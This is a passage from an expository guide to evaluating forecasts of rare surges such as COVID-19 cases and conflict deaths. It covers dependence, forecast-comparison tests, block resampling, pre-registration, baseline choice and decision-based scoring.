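Many real tests are much shorter. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) evaluated ten weeks of forecasts in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They reported coverage as counts of weeks, which makes the small sample obvious. The 95% intervals of their main ensemble contained the number of new German cases one week ahead in nine of the ten weeks. Even intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes in the long run would do at least this well 38% of the time.

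These figures assume that weeks are independent. If exceedances always came in runs of three, the 340-week test would reject correct forecasts about 16% of the time instead of 5%. To correct for this, the evaluator would have to count runs instead of weeks and need about three times as many weeks to have the same chance of detecting the fault.

### One war, many misses

A single surge can cause many misses at once. In the VIEWS challenge, entrants forecast all 12 months of a year using data up to the previous October. If a war began in November and spread over 20 grid cells, none of the 240 forecasts for those cells in the following year could reflect it. Similarly, the 1,120 series that Huang and colleagues built from news reports all come from one part of the world, and the same few wars caused the largest surges in their test periods.

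*Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions* (2026) uses data recorded every 15 minutes. Its most extreme category had 404 time steps, but they came in episodes of one to three hours, so the paper estimates that they were worth only about 30 to 100 independent observations. The 95% interval for the detection score in that category, on a scale from 0 to 1, ran from 0.32 to 0.72.

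A common correction for dependence over time uses the correlation r between each score difference and the next. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which compares weather models, gives the effective number of observations as

N × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.8, 300 weeks carry about as much information as 33 independent weeks. The formula assumes the correlation fades geometrically, so it overstates the effective number of weeks if the influence of surges lasts longer than that.

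Adding more places to an evaluation helps less when their results are correlated. If the score differences of every pair of places have correlation ρ, m places give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 districts give as much as about nine independent ones, and 1,000 give as much as just under ten. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) found strong dependence of this kind between countries in OECD and IMF economic forecasts, and attributed it to common shocks such as the global financial crisis.

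### Is the difference between two forecasters real?

The standard way to compare two forecasters is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each period, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. If d is the average difference over T periods, the test statistic is

DM = √T × d / σ

Here σ² is the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance plus terms for the correlation between nearby periods. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the evaluator rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. The test makes no assumptions about how the forecasts were produced, but it requires that the differences behave the same way throughout the record, have a finite variance and are only weakly dependent over time.

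The last requirement often fails when one forecast is a crude baseline. A forecast of zero, for instance, is wrong in the same direction in every month of a long war. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test becomes less able to detect a real difference as dependence increases. When dependence is strong enough, the test also rejects equal accuracy too often when the forecasts are equally accurate. As a result, it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor baseline than to show that it beats a better one. In the paper's example, the test did not find a simple model of euro-area inflation significantly better than a constant forecast of 2%, even at short horizons, where the model was more accurate.

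Rare surges can also violate the requirement that score differences have finite variance. In simulations with heavy-tailed score differences, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, found that a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it up to 70% of the time, and a longer record didn't help. The variance is infinite if the chance of exceeding a large value x falls more slowly than x^(−2). The earlier estimate for the deadliness of events within wars had a tail exponent of 1.5. If monthly deaths had the same tail, absolute errors would have infinite variance and squared errors would have an infinite mean. Real death tolls are finite, but the largest month could still dominate the average in any record of realistic length.

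The earlier example of a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths shows that the problem can arise without a heavy tail. On the CRPS, the honest forecast loses to a forecast of zero by 0.1 in every quiet month and wins by 19.9 in a surge. There is a 37% chance of no surge in 100 months, in which case the forecast of zero wins every month. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in favour of the worse forecaster a type III error. The honest forecast would need roughly 3,000 independent months for an 80% chance of a significant win.

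Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which recalculates the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the record and uses its variation to judge significance. They applied it to forecasts of large losses on emerging-market currencies. With the standard test, they found one elaborate model significantly better than all nine competitors, but with subsampling they found no significant evidence that simple forecasts based on recent data were worse than any of the elaborate ones.

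These tests compare two forecasters at a time. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* compares many models but reports no formal test, because its authors thought it was unclear how best to do one.

### Resampling whole blocks

Another way to measure uncertainty is to resample the record in blocks. The evaluator cuts the record into stretches of, say, six months, keeping all places together so that a war is not split up. A program then draws blocks at random, with replacement, until it has a record of the original length, and recalculates the average score difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate range for the true difference.

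Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but there must be enough of them to show how much the results vary. According to Coroneo and Iacone, earlier simulations suggest that resampling is reliable only if dependence is not too strong relative to the length of the record. Resampling also can't produce a surge larger than any in the data.

A single year can decide a ranking, as these invented average scores show (lower is better):

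| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Average without year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 98 | 25 | 10.4 |
| Model B | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 70 | 22 | 12.4 |

Model B wins over all six years, but model A wins in each of the first five. If we resample whole years, about a third of the samples leave out year 6, and model A wins in exactly those samples. B's average lead of 3 has a standard error of 5, so six years are not enough to tell which model is better. Similarly, the VIEWS baseline that repeats the last observed count beats a forecast of all zeros only if 2023 is left out.

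Such a reversal doesn't justify discarding year 6, which may be the year that matters most to users, but readers should know that the ranking depends on it.

### What to decide before the outcomes are known

An evaluator who chooses the score and threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find a test that a favoured model passes. If ten independent combinations of score and threshold each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

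Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues avoided this by registering their protocol on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. They specified that they would focus on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because changes in public health measures make longer forecasts hard to judge. They also gave any model that missed a week the worst score of any forecast for that week, since a team could otherwise improve its average by skipping a difficult week. They left out the results of models that covered less than two-thirds of the period.

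The protocol should list the forecast dates and the data available on each, because a test on past data can easily use information that a forecaster would not have had. For December 2018, for example, Mittermaier and colleagues had to forecast 14 months ahead from data ending in October 2017. The last month they could train on was August 2016, because the outcome 14 months after any later month was still unknown in October 2017. They also chose their model settings using only data up to October 2017. Even with these precautions, a test on past data is weaker evidence than forecasts made before the events.

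Evaluators must also decide which version of the outcome data to score forecasts against. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 COVID-19 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts and the others did not, so part of the difference in their scores came from knowing about the change to the records. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second data source and got similar overall results. For conflict, Hegre and colleagues used final UCDP data up to 2023 but had only provisional "candidate" data for early 2024. A protocol can specify, for example, scoring against the data as published six months after each outcome and again against the final data.

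Finally, the protocol should state the surge thresholds, the main score and the baselines. VIEWS added some baselines during the challenge, labelled them "post hoc" and decided not to judge entries against them, because participants had not known about them from the start. It still published the baselines' scores, a sensible compromise because a late baseline can be informative even if using it to pick a winner would be unfair.

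### Why a weak baseline flatters a model

The German death counts in the COVID-19 study show how much the baseline can matter. The registered baseline repeated the last weekly count, and Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues also tried one that extended the recent trend. The table gives average weighted interval scores, which approximate the CRPS:

| Forecast of weekly deaths in Germany | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
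|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 263 | 510 |
| Recent trend continues | 134 | 246 |
| Median ensemble of the teams' models | 135 | 216 |

One week ahead, the ensemble's score for deaths was about half that of the first baseline, which forecast no change, but no better than that of the second (lower scores are better). The no-change forecast was easy to beat because deaths rose fairly steadily during those weeks. It was much harder to beat for German cases, which levelled off for about half the period. Two weeks ahead, the no-change forecast scored 25,543 on cases, against 25,017 for the ensemble.

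*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) found a similar gap with simulated epidemics. Nineteen models beat a baseline that used the typical change in other simulated epidemics, but only seven beat a standard epidemic equation that tracks how many people are susceptible, infectious or recovered. The equation's forecast was a single number, so a version that gave a full distribution would probably have been even harder to beat.

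The EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, published as *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, ask authors to justify their choice of baseline. If a published model already beats the simple ones, the guidelines recommend comparing with that model where possible. For event counts, it makes sense to use several baselines:

- A forecast of all zeros tests whether a model does better than ignoring the risk, though on the CRPS this can be surprisingly hard in quiet places.
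- Repeating the last count tests whether a model can anticipate change.
- A distribution made from a place's recent counts tests whether a model adds anything to knowing which places are violent and how much their counts vary.
- A fitted self-exciting model, with its full simulated distribution, tests whether a model knows more than how bursts usually continue and fade.

A model that beats only the first two may have learned little more than that violence persists.

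### Judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to

Forecast users often care less about a score than about whether to prepare. Suppose preparing for a surge costs C, an unprepared surge causes a loss L, and preparation prevents the whole loss. Without preparation, the expected loss is pL, where p is the chance of a surge. It therefore pays to prepare when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If preparation prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles. The threshold is low when the loss from a surge is far greater than the cost of preparing for it, as in Mueller and Rauh's argument for acting on imprecise warnings of war.

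A forecaster with a better average score can lead users to worse decisions. Suppose a surge kills 100 people and there are no deaths otherwise. The chance of a surge is 1% in each of 900 district-months and 10% in each of 100 tense ones. If an unprepared surge costs 20 times as much as preparing, users should prepare when the chance is above 5%.

| Forecaster | Stated chance, quiet | Stated chance, tense | Average CRPS | Total expected cost |
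|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1% | 10% | 1.79 | 280 |
| Understates the tense cases | 1% | 4% | 1.83 | 380 |
| Always zero | 0% | 0% | 1.90 | 380 |
| Exaggerates the tense cases | 1% | 30% | 2.19 | 280 |

The forecaster who exaggerates has the worst CRPS, even worse than always forecasting zero, but users who follow these forecasts prepare in exactly the right places. Users who follow the forecaster with the second-best CRPS never prepare, because that forecaster's error, though smaller, puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold.

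The result depends on the user's costs. If preparing costs 4 instead of 1, the threshold is 20% and preparing in the tense districts is a mistake. Following the exaggerated forecasts then costs 580, while following any of the others costs 380. The CRPS can be understood as an average over users with different ratios of C to L, so it may not reflect what matters to any one of them.

Some forecasts are used to decide how much to prepare. If each hospital bed costs C and each patient without a bed causes a loss L, the best number of beds is the 1 − C/L quantile of the forecast. If C is 1 and L is 20, that is the 95% quantile, which a median forecast does not provide.

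Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, studied the related problem of dividing a fixed supply among places. They used forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave, and assumed the country could treat 15,000 new patients a day. The best division gives every state the same forecast chance of having enough. They then counted the untreated patients who could have been treated under a perfect division.

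For 3 January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best average interval score of ten models (102), but its division of the supply among states was the third-worst, with 1,358 patients missing out unnecessarily. CU-select had a worse interval score (133) because its forecasts were generally too low, but its division was the best, with 669 patients missing out, because it predicted more accurately which states would need more than others. Over 13 weeks, no individual model did better than dividing the supply in proportion to population. The main ensemble did, with an average of 389 patients missing out, compared with 464 for the division by population.

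This measure suits decisions about how to divide a fixed supply, but not about how large the supply should be, because doubling all of a model's forecasts could leave the division unchanged. The supply limit was also hypothetical, so the results show how a ranking can change but not how many patients better forecasts would have helped. Gerding and colleagues add that their score is proper only if forecasters know about it in advance, which is another reason to choose the score before the test.

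### A short reporting template

A test report can fit in a small table, like this one for an invented model tested on 60 months in 40 districts. A surge was defined in advance as at least 25 deaths in a month. The ranges come from resampling six-month blocks.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall score | CRPS of 2.10, against 2.16 for a fitted self-exciting model (95% range for the difference: −0.21 to 0.05) |
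| Tail score | Threshold-weighted CRPS from 25 deaths upwards of 1.31, against 1.38 |
| Exceedances of the 97.5% quantile | 84 in 2,400 district-months, in nine separate episodes; 60 expected (95% range for the rate: 1.9% to 5.6%) |
| Surges by forecast risk | Below 1%: 6 expected, 11 occurred; 1% to 10%: 16 expected, 17 occurred; above 10%: 30 expected, 27 occurred |
| Influence of the largest event | Without the largest war, CRPS of 1.24, against 1.19 for the self-exciting model |

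The model has the better overall score, but its lead depends on one war, and the range for the difference includes zero. The exceedances came in only nine episodes, so their high number isn't clear evidence that the model under-predicts surges. The places with the lowest forecast risk had 11 surges, nearly twice as many as expected. This would be much stronger evidence that the model generally understates low risks if five of those surges came from unrelated outbreaks than if all five belonged to the same war.
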